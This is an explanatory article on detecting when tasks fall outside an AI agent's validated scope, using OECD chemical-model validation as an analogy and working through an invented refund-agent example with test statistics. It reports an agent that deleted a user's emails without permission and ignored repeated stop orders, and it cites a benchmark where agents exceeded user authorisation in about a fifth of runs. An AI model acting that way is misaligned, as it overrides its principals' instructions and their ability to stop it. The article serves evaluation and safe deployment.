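# How to detect when a task falls outside an AI agent's validated scope

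## What it means for a task to be outside an agent's validated scope

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a mail program or a payment system, often over many steps. Before people rely on an agent, they usually test it on a sample of tasks. They then give it other tasks, some of which differ from the tested ones in ways that affect whether it succeeds. An agent's validated scope is the set of tasks on which tests have shown it succeeds often enough for a stated use. Detecting that a task is outside this scope means noticing the difference before or during the work, early enough to ask, stop or pass the task to a person. Toxicologists have a very similar problem with computer models that predict how poisonous a chemical is. Since 2004, the member countries of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, have asked that such models come with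 a statement of which chemicals they cover.

### A test inbox and a real one

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, wrote on X that OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, had started deleting her email without asking. She had told it to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". A screenshot reproduced in Willison (2026) shows Yue asking the agent at 6:00 pm what it was doing, then ordering it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03, while it kept issuing commands to clear out everything old. She stopped it by running to the computer and killing the processes. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she lost hundreds of emails.

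Yue explained that the same workflow had worked well for weeks on a small "toy" inbox. The real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the surrounding software replaces a session's history with a shorter summary when the session nears the limit of the text that a model can take in at once. The summary apparently left out the instruction to wait. She was not sure that this was the only cause, because she had also tried to delete every "be proactive" instruction from the agent's configuration files and may have missed one. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that she called the step from the toy inbox to the full one a "rookie mistake".

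An experiment modelled on the incident makes her explanation more plausible. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent tools to list, read and delete emails. They asked it to suggest deletions but not to act until told to. Once the session passed 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the software compacted it into a summary. A scripted message such as "continue" then told the agent to resume, without authorising any deletion. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, it deleted emails in 30 of them, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had left out the instruction to wait.

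In a separate test on transcripts of tool use, Wang and colleagues found that summaries of 10,000-token histories could keep about 90% of such rules, but the share fell as the histories grew. A small inbox might never have exposed the fault, however long Yue tested it, so her weeks of success were good evidence only about small inboxes.

### The same problem in chemistry

The OECD's (2007) guidance on models that predict toxicity defines validation as the process of establishing that a method is reliable and relevant for a defined purpose. Under this definition, a method is validated only for a particular purpose. The guidance covers quantitative structure–activity relationship (QSAR) models, which are fitted to chemicals with known measurements and predict a chemical's property from its structure. A QSAR model's applicability domain is the range of chemicals for which it predicts with a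 given reliability.

The guidance illustrates the idea with alcohols. Suppose a chemist knows how strongly ethanol, propanol, butanol, hexanol and heptanol act as narcotics, and fits a straight line to those values against molecular weight. Pentanol is inside the domain because it belongs to the same family and its weight falls between those of two measured alcohols. Methanol and octanol also belong to the family, but they are outside the domain because methanol is lighter than all the measured alcohols and octanol is heavier.

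For a case with error figures, take the fish-toxicity model in Wang, Yu and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Toxicities to Vibrio fischeri and Fish*. They fitted it to 121 fairly inert compounds, among them alkanes, alcohols and ethers:

$$\log \frac{1}{LC_{50}} = 0.883 \, \log K_{OW} + 1.16$$

Here $LC_{50}$ is the concentration that kills half the fish within 96 hours, and $K_{OW}$ measures how much more readily the chemical dissolves in octanol, an oily alcohol, than in water. $K_{OW}$ alone accounts for 94% of the variation in toxicity among the 121 compounds, which harm fish by disrupting cell membranes.

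The equation fit a different class of compounds poorly. For 16 of 22 α,β-unsaturated esters, whose structure lets them react chemically with proteins, the true toxicity was more than ten times what the equation predicts. The equation has no term for reactivity, but it still returns a figure for an ester as it does for an alkane, with nothing to show that the figure is less reliable.

A chemical can fall outside the domain because it is a new kind, like the esters, or because it is a familiar kind with a value beyond the tested range, like octanol. Yue's real inbox resembles octanol, because the job was the same and only the size had changed. A difference of that sort can still matter. OECD also cites acrolein, the first member of a family of aldehydes, which is considerably more toxic than the trend among the other members predicts.

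The comparison with chemistry is inexact because chemists have agreed ways to compute a molecule's weight or $K_{OW}$, but a task like "clean up my inbox" has no comparable list of measurements.

### Four meanings of "out of scope"

People who build and test agents use "out of scope" for at least four different problems. Suppose an online shop has a refund agent that can read orders, look up the refund policy, send money back to a customer's card or gift-card balance, and write to the customer. Its tests covered only orders paid for by card.

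| Request to the invented refund agent | Problem | What would resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| Refund an order that the customer paid for half by gift card and half by card | Unvalidated: no test included a split payment | Tests on such orders, or a person who handles this one |
| Refund €900, when the shop lets the agent refund at most €200 | Not permitted | Approval from someone with the authority |
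| Refund a purchase from a street shop whose sales records the agent cannot open | Impossible with the tools at hand | Another tool, or a person who has access |
| "Please refund my order", from a customer with two recent orders | Underspecified | A question to the customer |

Suppose a customer asks for a refund on an order paid partly by card and partly by gift card. The shop's policy allows the refund, the payment tool can carry it out, and the customer has said clearly what they want. Checks of the agent's permissions and tools would both let the request through. The task is outside the agent's validated scope only because there is no evidence that the agent divides the money correctly between the card and the gift card. It would also be outside that scope if the shop had tested split payments and found that the agent often got them wrong.

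Security testers mostly use "out of scope" to mean "not permitted". *ScopeBench* (2026) tests agents that carry out penetration tests, which are authorised attacks meant to find a system's weak points. In this setting, a machine is out of scope if the client has not agreed to have it attacked. The benchmark runs each scenario once with no limits, to measure what the agent can do, and once under a stated scope. Without the unrestricted run, an agent that failed under the limits might have been incapable, confused by the extra instructions, or unwilling to go outside the scope, and its score would be the same in each case.

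In practice, an agent's capability does not seem to predict whether it stays within its permissions. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) summarises a benchmark in which agents went beyond what the user had authorised in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. Across 24 combinations of model, software and reasoning effort, the rate of overstepping had no correlation with the rate of finishing the task. The benchmark's designers chose situations that tempt agents to overstep, so the 19.2% does not apply to everyday use. The missing correlation is the more useful result, since it suggests that capability and staying within permissions need to be checked separately.

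Other tests use different categories. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) sorts 38 awkward questions into ambiguous, invalid, out-of-scope, unavailable and ethically doubtful ones, which is close to the table above. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of agents that act on things they have made up, groups questions that lack context with questions outside the agent's remit. That is reasonable for its purpose, because an agent should not make up an answer in either case. It would be a poor basis for handling the split payment, because the customer has already given all the details and asking for more would not help the shop.

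Yue's case involved two of the four. Her request, to suggest deletions from a very large inbox, was clear, permitted and feasible, but unvalidated. The agent then deleted emails without permission. The best time for this kind of detector to flag the task would have been at the start, when the size of the inbox was already visible and the agent hadn't deleted anything.

### Why a good average settles little about one task

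Suppose the shop tested its invented agent on 200 requests. Of these, 180 were refunds for single items, and the agent got 175 right. In the other 20 a customer was sending back part of a discounted bundle, and it got 9 right. The overall score is 184 out of 200, or 92%, and it describes neither kind of request: the agent succeeds on 97% of single items and 45% of bundles. In symbols, the average is

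$$A = \sum_k w_k a_k$$

where $a_k$ is the success rate on tasks of kind $k$ and $w_k$ is the share of the test set that they make up. If bundles grew to half of all requests, the average would drop to about 71% with no change in the agent. Split payments have a weight of zero in the test set, so any success rate on them, from 0 to 100%, is compatible with the 92%.

This matters more because agents' abilities are uneven. A human clerk who handles ordinary refunds well can probably manage a split payment, but that inference is less reliable for an agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the common word "jagged" to describe agents' abilities, which are very strong in some domains and weaker in others compared with people.

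Two agents with the same mean accuracy can differ substantially in how consistently they perform when repeating a task (*Life After Benchmark Saturation*, 2026), so even one success on exactly the task in question is weak evidence that an agent will succeed again. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scored 15 models on twelve measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

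The average score still has some value. In the small sample in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, the more accurate agents were also more consistent, and an agent that scores 92% is surely more likely to succeed at an unfamiliar task than one that scores 40%. But a high average is only a reason for optimism before testing, and a shop that relies on it when it pays out real money has skipped the validation.

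### Outside the scope does not mean bound to fail

A task is outside the validated scope when the agent's performance on it is unknown, or when tests have shown that performance to be poor. The agent may still succeed at such a task. For example, Wang and colleagues also list 20 α,β-unsaturated alcohols, another reactive class that the fish model's equation was not meant for. The equation underestimated the toxicity of 10 of them by more than tenfold, but it came within a factor of ten for 9. More recently, *Uptake and Biotransformation Govern the Toxicity of Reactive Acrylamides* compared the toxicity of a family of reactive compounds in zebrafish embryos with a similar baseline. Four were within a factor of ten of the baseline, and six were more toxic than that.

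The inbox experiment shows the same pattern. Only 25 of the 100 summaries kept the rule about waiting, so the agent resumed work without it in the other 75 sessions. An alarm at the moment of compaction would have been justified in all 75, even though the agent deleted nothing in 47 of them.

The OECD also warns that a prediction can be unreliable for a chemical inside the domain, for instance because the chemical causes harm through a mechanism the model does not capture. It says no absolute boundary separates reliable from unreliable predictions. Widening the domain covers more chemicals but makes the predictions worse. Where to draw the line depends on the use, and later OECD guidance adds that even a valid model's predictions are not all acceptable for every regulatory purpose. The invented shop might let its agent draft replies about bundles for staff to correct, but not let it make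 payouts on bundles.

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is a family of machine learning methods that flag inputs unlike a model's training or test data. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) treats the whole decision about whether an agent should accept a request as an OOD detection problem. But a task can resemble the tested tasks and still fall outside validated scope, if the agent did badly on those tests. OOD detection could flag the split payment, which resembles nothing in the tests. It would miss the discounted bundles, because the tests included 20 of them, but the agent got 11 of those wrong. A detector therefore needs a reference set that contains both the tested tasks and their recorded outcomes, so it can check whether the agent has handled similar tasks and how well it did.

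After an alarm, the agent should abstain by declining, asking or handing the task over instead of acting. Agents do not reliably do this unprompted. In the drug-discovery tests, which included a request to design a metal-organic framework (a porous crystal of metal and carbon-based parts), a grading model consistently rated the agent's answers to out-of-scope and unavailable requests as clear and relevant. However, *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* reports that the agent seldom recognised that the class of molecule was outside its scope.

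## Writing down the scope, following the OECD principles for chemical models

A detector can compare a new task only with a scope that somebody has written down, and an overall score like the hypothetical refund agent's 92% doesn't define one. Toxicologists agreed two decades ago on what to record about their models, and most of it applies to agents. The differences affect what goes into the reference set and how large the set must be.

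### The five principles of 2004

The OECD's member countries agreed on five principles for validating QSAR models in November 2004. They adapted them from a list proposed at a 2002 workshop in Setubal, Portugal, according to *The role of validation in establishing the scientific credibility of predictive toxicology*. Under OECD's *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2004), a model should come with:

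1. "a defined endpoint", meaning the property that the model predicts and the experiment that measures it, since different protocols can give different values for what sounds like the same property;
2. "an unambiguous algorithm", so that other people can see how the model arrives at a prediction and check its performance;
3. "a defined domain of applicability", because every model is reliable only for some structures, properties and mechanisms of action;
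4. "appropriate measures of goodness-of-fit, robustness and predictivity", which cover both the chemicals used to build the model and chemicals kept apart from it;
5. "a mechanistic interpretation, if possible", which links the chemical's measured features to its effect.

The OECD wants modellers to look for a mechanism and document what they find, but it deliberately does not reject a model whose mechanism is unknown.

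In its 2007 guidance, OECD defines the applicability domain as the "response and chemical structure space" in which a model predicts "with a given reliability". Structure space covers the model's inputs, such as molecular weight or the presence of a chemical group. Response space is the range of its outputs. A model fitted only to mildly toxic chemicals is extrapolating when it predicts that a chemical is extremely toxic, even if the chemical's structure resembles those it was fitted to. Similarly, if the refunds in the invented shop's tests of an agent ran from €5 to €120, a proposed payout of €190 is outside the tested range, although the shop permits payouts of up to €200.

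The domain is also specific to each model. Two models built from the same chemicals can have different domains if they use different descriptors or statistical methods. Likewise, two agents tested on the same tasks can have different scopes.

Under REACH, the EU's chemicals law, a company may use a model's result in place of a laboratory test only if the substance falls within the model's domain. The clause, reproduced in REACH Online's *Qualitative or Quantitative structure-activity relationship ((Q)SAR)*, also requires a scientifically valid model, a result adequate for the purpose, and documentation. In Britain, COM's *Guidance on the use of QSAR models to predict genotoxicity* likewise calls for a valid model and a substance within its domain.

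Modellers still often leave out the domain. Evangelista and Papa (2025), in *A Review of Quantitative Structure–Activity Relationship (QSAR) Models*, examined 86 models, published between 2010 and 2024, that predict whether a chemical disrupts the thyroid hormone system. They found no explicit domain for 32 of them, or about 37%. Some of these omissions are fairly harmless, because four of the models cover only polychlorinated biphenyls or close derivatives, small families of industrial chemicals whose limits are easy to guess. But modellers had tested 83 of the 86 on chemicals not used to build the model, so at least 29 of the 32 had test results without a statement of where those results apply.

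### Why a valid model is not enough

A valid model can still give an unacceptable prediction, so OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) added four principles for individual predictions: the input should be correct, the substance should be within the model's domain, the prediction should be reliable, and the outcome should be fit for the regulatory purpose.

A reliability check is still useful after a domain check because developers define the domain once, for the whole model, whereas an assessor judges reliability for one chemical and can use evidence that the developers never had. An important piece of evidence is how well the model predicts measured values for the most similar chemicals.

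*Assessment of (Q)SAR predictions and results* (Gissi, 2023) gives the example of a new chemical that is a straight-chain amine with eight carbon atoms. If the model predicts similar amines with six to ten carbons well, the uncertainty is low. If the only data are for amines with three to six carbons, and the model predicts those well, the uncertainty is medium. If there are data for amines with six to ten carbons but the model got one of them wrong, the uncertainty is high. The example treats an error on a very similar chemical as worse than having no data on very similar chemicals, and this seems right for agents' tasks too.

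When an assessor compares a substance with the domain, OECD allows for three outcomes:

- **Inside.** The substance meets the developers' criteria, and none of the model's stated limitations apply.
- **Clearly outside.** The assessor should set the prediction aside unless there is a good reason to keep it, for example because nobody can carry out the experiment and the regulator still needs a number.
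- **Borderline.** The substance is near the edge of the domain, or the assessor cannot establish how it relates to the domain. The prediction may still be acceptable for some purposes, and the evidence on reliability decides.

A written exclusion overrides a numerical range. If the developers say a model is meant only for certain classes of organic chemicals, a substance from another class is clearly outside the model's scope, even if its weight and solubility fall within the tested values. For the same reason, the refund agent's scope statement should exclude discounted bundles by name, even when the amount, currency and card are ordinary.

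The principle that an outcome should be fit for purpose includes a requirement the OECD calls decidability. Suppose a rule depends on whether a chemical's solubility in water is above or below 0.10 mg per litre, and the model predicts 0.09 with high uncertainty. That might be the best prediction available, but it doesn't settle whether the solubility is above or below the threshold. Small test sets create the same difficulty for agents.

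The second edition of the OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework*, published in 2024, added a reporting format for results based on several predictions. This format may be the better template for long agent jobs made up of several subtasks, each with its own test record.

### A scope statement for an agent

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft for the financial industry, is the closest existing document for agents. According to the draft, no published standard specifies how to state, in testable form, what a deployed agent may do and under what conditions. The proposed Profile names the agent's model version, surrounding software, tools and credentials. It also lists the conditions and kinds of action that its claim covers, the test results, what is out of scope, and the changes that would void the claim. For each important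 entry, it records whether the information was measured, read from the configuration, taken from a signed document or merely attested. An agent that fails a critical safety requirement gets no Profile, even if its average score is high.

Hsu and colleagues borrow one of their central terms, "operational design domain", from automated driving, where it means the conditions in which a car's automation is meant to work. According to *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026), most audits of algorithms assess a system's general properties without considering the conditions in which it is meant to work.

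A Profile is broader than a statement of validated scope, because much of it concerns permissions and containment. That breadth is useful to a bank, but a Profile written at the level of "customer refunds" would allow the split payment, which was never tested. The OECD principles focus on what the tests covered. The table below turns each principle into a field and fills it in for the invented refund agent.

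| OECD principle | Field in the scope statement | Entry for the invented refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Defined endpoint | Success criterion | The correct amount reaches the correct card on the first attempt, the message to the customer states that amount, and no other record changes |
| Unambiguous algorithm | Fixed model, prompt and tools | One dated model version, one saved prompt, four tools with their settings |
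| Defined domain | Domain and known limits | Refunds of €5 to €120, in euros, to one card. Excluded: parts of discounted bundles. Too few tests: foreign currencies. Untested: split payments |
| Measures of performance | Success rates inside the domain | Tests and passes for each kind of refund, with an upper limit on the failure rate |
| Mechanistic interpretation | A reason to expect success | The payment tool calculates the refund for each item, so the agent has to choose only the item and the card |

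The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, drew up a form for chemical models that is worth copying in detail. The form, *QSAR Model Reporting Format (Version 1.2)* (2008), has separate fields for the domain, the method used to assess it, the software for that method and the limits of applicability. Modellers also use it to report whether the set of chemicals used for external validation is large enough and representative of the domain. If they cannot fill in a field, they write "no information available". An agent's developers should have to do the same, because readers can easily take a blank to mean there is no problem.

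The scope and the success rate depend on each other. The OECD asks for performance to be measured inside the domain and notes that a narrower domain generally improves it. Suppose the invented shop has extended its test set from 200 tasks to 500, and the agent passed 460, again 92%. Forty of the 500 tasks were refunds on bundles, and the agent passed 18 of those. If the scope excludes bundle refunds, the agent passed 442 of the remaining 460 tasks, or 96%.

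The shop can legitimately exclude bundles, because it can recognise them before work begins and pass them to a person. But it could also keep excluding tasks until all 40 failures were gone, and then report a 100% success rate. To prevent this, each exclusion should be a rule that somebody can apply to a new request without knowing how it will turn out. The shop should also confirm the improved score on fresh tasks, since it drew the boundary after seeing the results. The OECD has a related concern that letting test chemicals influence how a model is built very likely leads to overestimates of its predictive power. For the same reason, tasks that developers used to tune an agent's prompt shouldn't count towards its success rate.

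### Where the translation strains

Chemists define a model's domain by its training set, the chemicals used to build the model. An agent's developers usually can't do this, because a language model's training data are largely unknown outside the company that trained it. Even a full list of the data would be of limited help, since a model may have read thousands of pages about refunds without ever using this shop's payment tool. The reference set therefore has to consist of tasks on which the agent has been tested.

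The OECD gives more weight to a chemical model's performance on similar chemicals when those chemicals were not in the training set, because that is closer to real use. Tested tasks meet this condition as long as they were not in the agent's training data, which is a fair assumption for a shop's private tests but a poor one for a public benchmark. But a few hundred tested tasks cover very little of what a modern agent can do, so a scope statement will leave out a lot of work at which the agent would have succeeded.

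Success is also harder to define than toxicity. In Gissi's slides, the match between a model's output and a regulation's requirement has low uncertainty when the model predicts the concentration that kills half the fish under a named OECD test guideline. It has high uncertainty when the output is described only as "fish acute toxicity". A success criterion like "the refund was handled properly" is vaguer than either. Chemists have some of this trouble too. OECD notes that a "no-observed-effect level" can be well defined for a regulator without referring to any specific effect on a specific organ.

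*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of validity. A test has task validity if an agent succeeds exactly when it has the capability being tested. It has outcome validity if the grader reports a success exactly when the agent succeeded. Outcome validity is hard to achieve because agents produce messages, files and changed records that a program cannot always compare with a single right answer.

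*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) collects published examples of well-known benchmarks getting this wrong. In OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary computer work, broken checks underestimated performance on the Chrome browser tasks by 28%. In SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, adding test cases changed 41% of the leaderboard. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that a checker verify exactly what the task states, accept every valid solution, and come with a figure for how often it rejects correct work.

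The success criterion must also state how many attempts the agent gets and how many must succeed. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, distinguish the chance that a single attempt succeeds from pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all $k$ do. Pass@k is reasonable for a programmer who can run an agent five times and keep the version that works, but it is the wrong measure for refunds, because the agent may have already paid the wrong card before it tries again.

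The fish-toxicity equation from 2016 is a fixed algorithm, so it will give the same figure for the same chemical in twenty years. An agent can take different steps each time it receives the same request, and its developers may replace the underlying model within months. Under Hsu and colleagues' rule, a model update that can alter tested behaviour ordinarily voids a Profile, as does a change to the surrounding software. After such a change, the shop should treat its own scope statement as void until it has repeated enough of the tests.

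The mechanistic principle translates least well, since nobody can yet fully explain why a language model gets a particular refund right. But some of the reasons lie outside the model, in ordinary code that people can read and check. In the invented shop, the payment tool calculates the refund for a single item. When a customer returns part of a bundle, the agent has to divide the discount itself, and it gets this wrong. For an order in a foreign currency, the agent has to decide whether to use the exchange rate from the day of purchase or the day of the refund. The shop has no such reason to expect success with these orders, so it should require more tests.

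According to OECD guidance, a chemical model whose domain rests on a known mechanism can predict reliably beyond the measured range. But in one series of aldehydes the guidance describes, the mechanism changes once the molecule has more than ten carbon atoms, and the relationship found for the smaller molecules no longer holds. For agents, a reason to expect reliable performance beyond the tested range is therefore best used to decide where to test first.

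### How many tests a region needs

A region here means a part of the scope that the shop wants to rely on separately, such as refunds in foreign currencies. The 500 invented tests include six of these, and the agent passed all six. To see how little that establishes, suppose that the agent fails a fraction $f$ of all such tasks. If the shop picked its six at random, the chance that the agent passes every one is $(1-f)^6$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $f$ at which this chance has dropped to 5%:

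$$f_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/6} \approx 0.39$$

An agent that fails 39% of foreign-currency refunds would pass six out of six tests about one time in twenty, so a perfect score does not rule out an agent too unreliable for a shop to use for payments.

The same calculation with other numbers of tests, and its extension to regions with some failures (known as the Clopper–Pearson limit), gives the full record:

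| Kind of refund (invented) | Tests | Passed | Observed failure rate | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One item, euros | 400 | 386 | 3.5% | 5.4% |
| Several items, euros | 54 | 50 | 7.4% | 16% |
| Part of a discounted bundle | 40 | 18 | 55% | 69% |
| Foreign currency | 6 | 6 | 0% | 39% |
| Split between card and gift card | 0 | – | – | 100% |

The upper limit for all 500 tasks together is about 10%, so the shop knows the average quite precisely but almost nothing about two of the five regions.

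Turning the formula round gives the number of tests. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below $f_0$, the agent must pass $n$ tests without a failure, where

$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - f_0)}$$

If the shop decides in advance to tolerate one or two failures, it needs more tests:

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests with no failures | Tests with one failure | Tests with two failures |
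|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

These figures depend on the confidence level. *CORE-RL* (2026), which evaluates agents trained by trial and error in simulations, uses 90% confidence and therefore requires about 45 clean runs for a 5% failure rate. At 95% confidence, the upper limit on the failure rate is approximately three divided by the number of clean tests. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) uses this approximation to show that establishing a failure rate of one in a billion by testing alone would take roughly three billion runs. With six clean tests, the approximation gives 50% instead of 39%, so the exact formula is better for regions with few tests.

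A rule that allows no failures often rejects good agents. An agent that fails 2% of the time has only a 30% chance of passing 59 tests without a failure. If the shop instead runs 153 tests and allows three failures, that chance rises to 63%, and the plan still rules out the same 5% failure rate. The shop has to choose the plan before it starts. If it keeps adding tests until the results look good, the 95% confidence level no longer holds, and it needs a limit that stays valid however often it checks the results. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* uses such limits and finds that they increase the number of tests only by a small factor.

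Many regions will have no clear answer, which is the decidability problem again. *AgentAssay* (2026) therefore uses three verdicts: an agent passes if the whole confidence interval for its success rate is at or above the required rate, fails if the whole interval is below it, and is otherwise inconclusive. In its worked example, the interval after 50 trials extends down to 78.9%, below the required 85%, so the verdict is inconclusive.

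Suppose the invented shop can tolerate a failure rate of up to 10% because it can correct most wrong refunds afterwards. Refunds of one item then pass, and bundles fail. Orders with several items are inconclusive, despite 54 tests and an observed failure rate below 10%. Foreign-currency orders are also inconclusive, and there is no evidence on split payments. Only refunds of one item belong inside the validated scope. Orders with several items and foreign-currency orders are borderline, and the shop could move either inside with more tests. Foreign-currency orders need 23 more tests if the agent keeps passing.

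Those have to be 23 new tasks. The shop might be tempted to run its six existing tasks ten times each and count 60 passes. Milletarì and Kundu show why this does not work. For $M$ tasks that the tester runs $N$ times each, the variance of the average success rate is

$$\text{Var}(\bar p) = \frac{\tau^2 + \mathbb{E}[\rho(1-\rho)/N]}{M}$$

where $\rho$ is the agent's chance of success on a given task and $\tau^2$ measures how much that chance differs from task to task. More runs shrink the part that contains $N$. They leave $\tau^2/M$ as it was, and only more tasks reduce that.

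Suppose the invented agent always succeeds on orders in currencies with two decimal places and always fails on orders in other currencies, such as the yen, which has no decimal places. If those other currencies make up a fifth of foreign orders, six random foreign orders would all be in two-decimal currencies about 26% of the time, since $0.8^6 \approx 0.26$. If the shop ran each of those six orders ten times, it would get 60 passes out of 60 without having tested the agent on yen.

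*Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026) recommends 50 repeated runs without a failure for each high-risk scenario, such as one involving personal data. This is a sensible way to test whether an agent handles one known situation consistently, but it doesn't test whether the agent can handle a region of situations.

New tasks can also be too alike. According to *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), a good test set contains structurally different sequences of tool calls rather than many near-duplicates. Fifty-nine refunds that differ only in the customer's name are closer to one task run 59 times. Ideally, the shop would draw its tests at random from real requests of that kind. If the mix of tests doesn't match the mix of real requests, the shop can re-weight the results for each class by how often that class occurs, as *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes. Re-weighting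 corrects the average, but it adds no evidence about foreign-currency requests if the shop has only six tests of them.

This assumes that the checker catches every failure. If the shop's checker catches only half of the wrong refunds, 59 clean tests rule out failure rates above about 10%, instead of 5%. Spending an hour testing the checker may therefore be more useful than running another dozen tests on the agent.

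For an agent that moves money, 59 varied tasks without a failure seems a reasonable minimum for calling a region validated, and 29 might be enough where a person reviews the work before it takes effect. Ten regions at 59 tests each would require 590 tests, more than the invented shop has run in total. The shop could save tests by merging regions, such as by treating all foreign currencies as one, but a merged region can hide a weakness like the one with the yen.

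## Describing tasks so that they can be compared

The scope statement for the invented refund agent sorts requests into kinds, but a new request may fit none of them neatly. To judge how close the request is to the tested tasks, the shop has to describe both with the same measurements, which chemists call descriptors.

### How chemists turn a molecule into numbers

Some descriptors are physical or chemical properties, such as molecular weight or $K_{OW}$. Others count parts of the structure, such as rings. In *From QSAR to deep learning*, Varsou, Tsoumanis and colleagues (2026) predicted whether chemicals cause mutations in bacteria. One of their programs computes 777 descriptors from a molecule's two-dimensional structure, and another computes 210.

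Chemists also use fingerprints. In its simplest form, a fingerprint is a long row of ones and zeros, each showing whether the molecule contains a particular fragment. The usual way to compare two fingerprints is Tanimoto similarity, which is the number of fragments that both molecules contain divided by the number that at least one of them contains:

$$T = \frac{c}{a + b - c}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of fragments in each molecule and $c$ is the number they share. Real fingerprints often have a thousand or more positions, but six are enough to compare two small esters:

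| Fragment | Methyl acrylate | Methyl propanoate |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon–oxygen double bond | 1 | 1 |
| Ester link | 1 | 1 |
| Methyl group on an oxygen | 1 | 1 |
| Carbon–carbon double bond | 1 | 0 |
| Methyl group on a carbon | 0 | 1 |
| Ring | 0 | 0 |

The molecules each have four of the fragments and share three, so $T = 3/(4+4-3) = 0.6$. The ring doesn't affect $T$ because neither molecule has one.

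Whether 0.6 is a sensible figure depends on what the chemist wants to predict. Both liquids boil at about 80 °C, so their boiling points are more similar than 0.6 suggests. Their toxicity is less similar. Methyl acrylate is one of the α,β-unsaturated esters that the fish-toxicity equation fits poorly, and its carbon–carbon double bond, which methyl propanoate lacks, makes it reactive. Tanimoto similarity gives this bond the same weight as a methyl group.

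The descriptors of a chemical have to be relevant to the property being predicted. If a relevant descriptor is missing, a dangerous chemical can look like a harmless one. Irrelevant descriptors make chemicals that behave alike look different, so a detector built on them would raise false alarms.

### Activity cliffs, in molecules and in requests

An activity cliff is a pair of very similar molecules with very different effects. Stereoisomers, which have the same atoms and bonds but a different arrangement in space, are an extreme case. Varsou and colleagues point out that one form of a drug can be safe and the other toxic. Of the descriptions they used, only a set of 11 three-dimensional descriptors could distinguish such forms. They therefore restricted the models that use those descriptors to the 5,362 of 7,255 chemicals whose spatial arrangement was unambiguous.

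Adding the missing descriptor removes this kind of cliff. If nobody knows which descriptor is missing, the only remedy is to measure more chemicals nearby.

Requests to agents have cliffs too. "Refund this order" and "refund all orders like this" share three of five distinct words, if "order" and "orders" count as the same word. Their Tanimoto similarity is therefore 0.6, the same as for the two esters. But the first request results in one refund, while the second might match 300 orders worth €100 each and result in €30,000 of refunds.

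The agent may handle each order in the batch as well as it handles an order on its own. In the invented tests, it got 96.5% of single-item refunds right. If its errors were independent, the chance of getting all 300 right would be $0.965^{300}$, or about 1 in 44,000. If the errors had a common cause, such as a misread policy, it might get all 300 wrong, which is arguably worse.

Other cliffs are closer to the chemical kind. If the agent always fails on currencies without decimal places, as the last section supposed, two requests that differ only in the words "dollars" and "yen" would be on opposite sides of a cliff. Wording can also make the same task look different. "My kettle arrived cracked and I want my money back" has no words in common with "refund this order", but it may be the same task.

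### Five ways to describe a task

There is no standard list of descriptors for agents' tasks. The main candidates differ in the features of a task they describe and in when they become available. A descriptor that is available only after the agent has sent a payment cannot prevent that payment from being wrong.

| Descriptor | What it captures | What it misses | Known before the work starts? |
|---|---|---|---|
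| Text embedding of the request | Topic and meaning of the words | Size and consequences of the job, and anything the text leaves out | Yes |
| Structured features: tools, steps, amounts, language, size of input, reversibility | Scale and stakes | Whatever nobody thought to record | Mostly, but the number of steps needs an estimate |
| Ratings of the abilities the task demands | Which kinds of reasoning and knowledge it needs, and how much | Local details, such as how one shop's payment tool behaves | Yes, if the request describes the whole task |
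| Time a skilled person needs | Length and, roughly, difficulty | The reason a task is hard | Only as an estimate |
| The model's internal activations | How the model represents the request | Surprises later in the job | Once the model has read the request |

A text embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The kettle complaint would probably get a list similar to that of "refund this order". But Summer Yue wanted the same thing from her agent in the toy inbox and in the real one, so an embedding of her request would hardly have changed, while counting the emails would have revealed the difference.

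Activations are the numbers that a model computes internally while it processes a text. They might reveal that a request is unfamiliar to the model even when the wording is ordinary. However, most companies that sell access to their models don't expose activations, and a shop that changes its model would have to collect them again for the whole reference set. It is also unclear whether activations predict better than outside descriptions. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) mentions earlier work in which uncertainty estimates taken from the model itself, many of which need some access to its internals, did no better than external predictors.

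Structured features of a task are often better taken from existing records than from the request. A customer who writes "please refund my order" is unlikely to mention having paid half by gift card, but the order record shows it. The shop's ordinary code can read that record before the agent starts, without changing anything.

### Evidence from ability ratings

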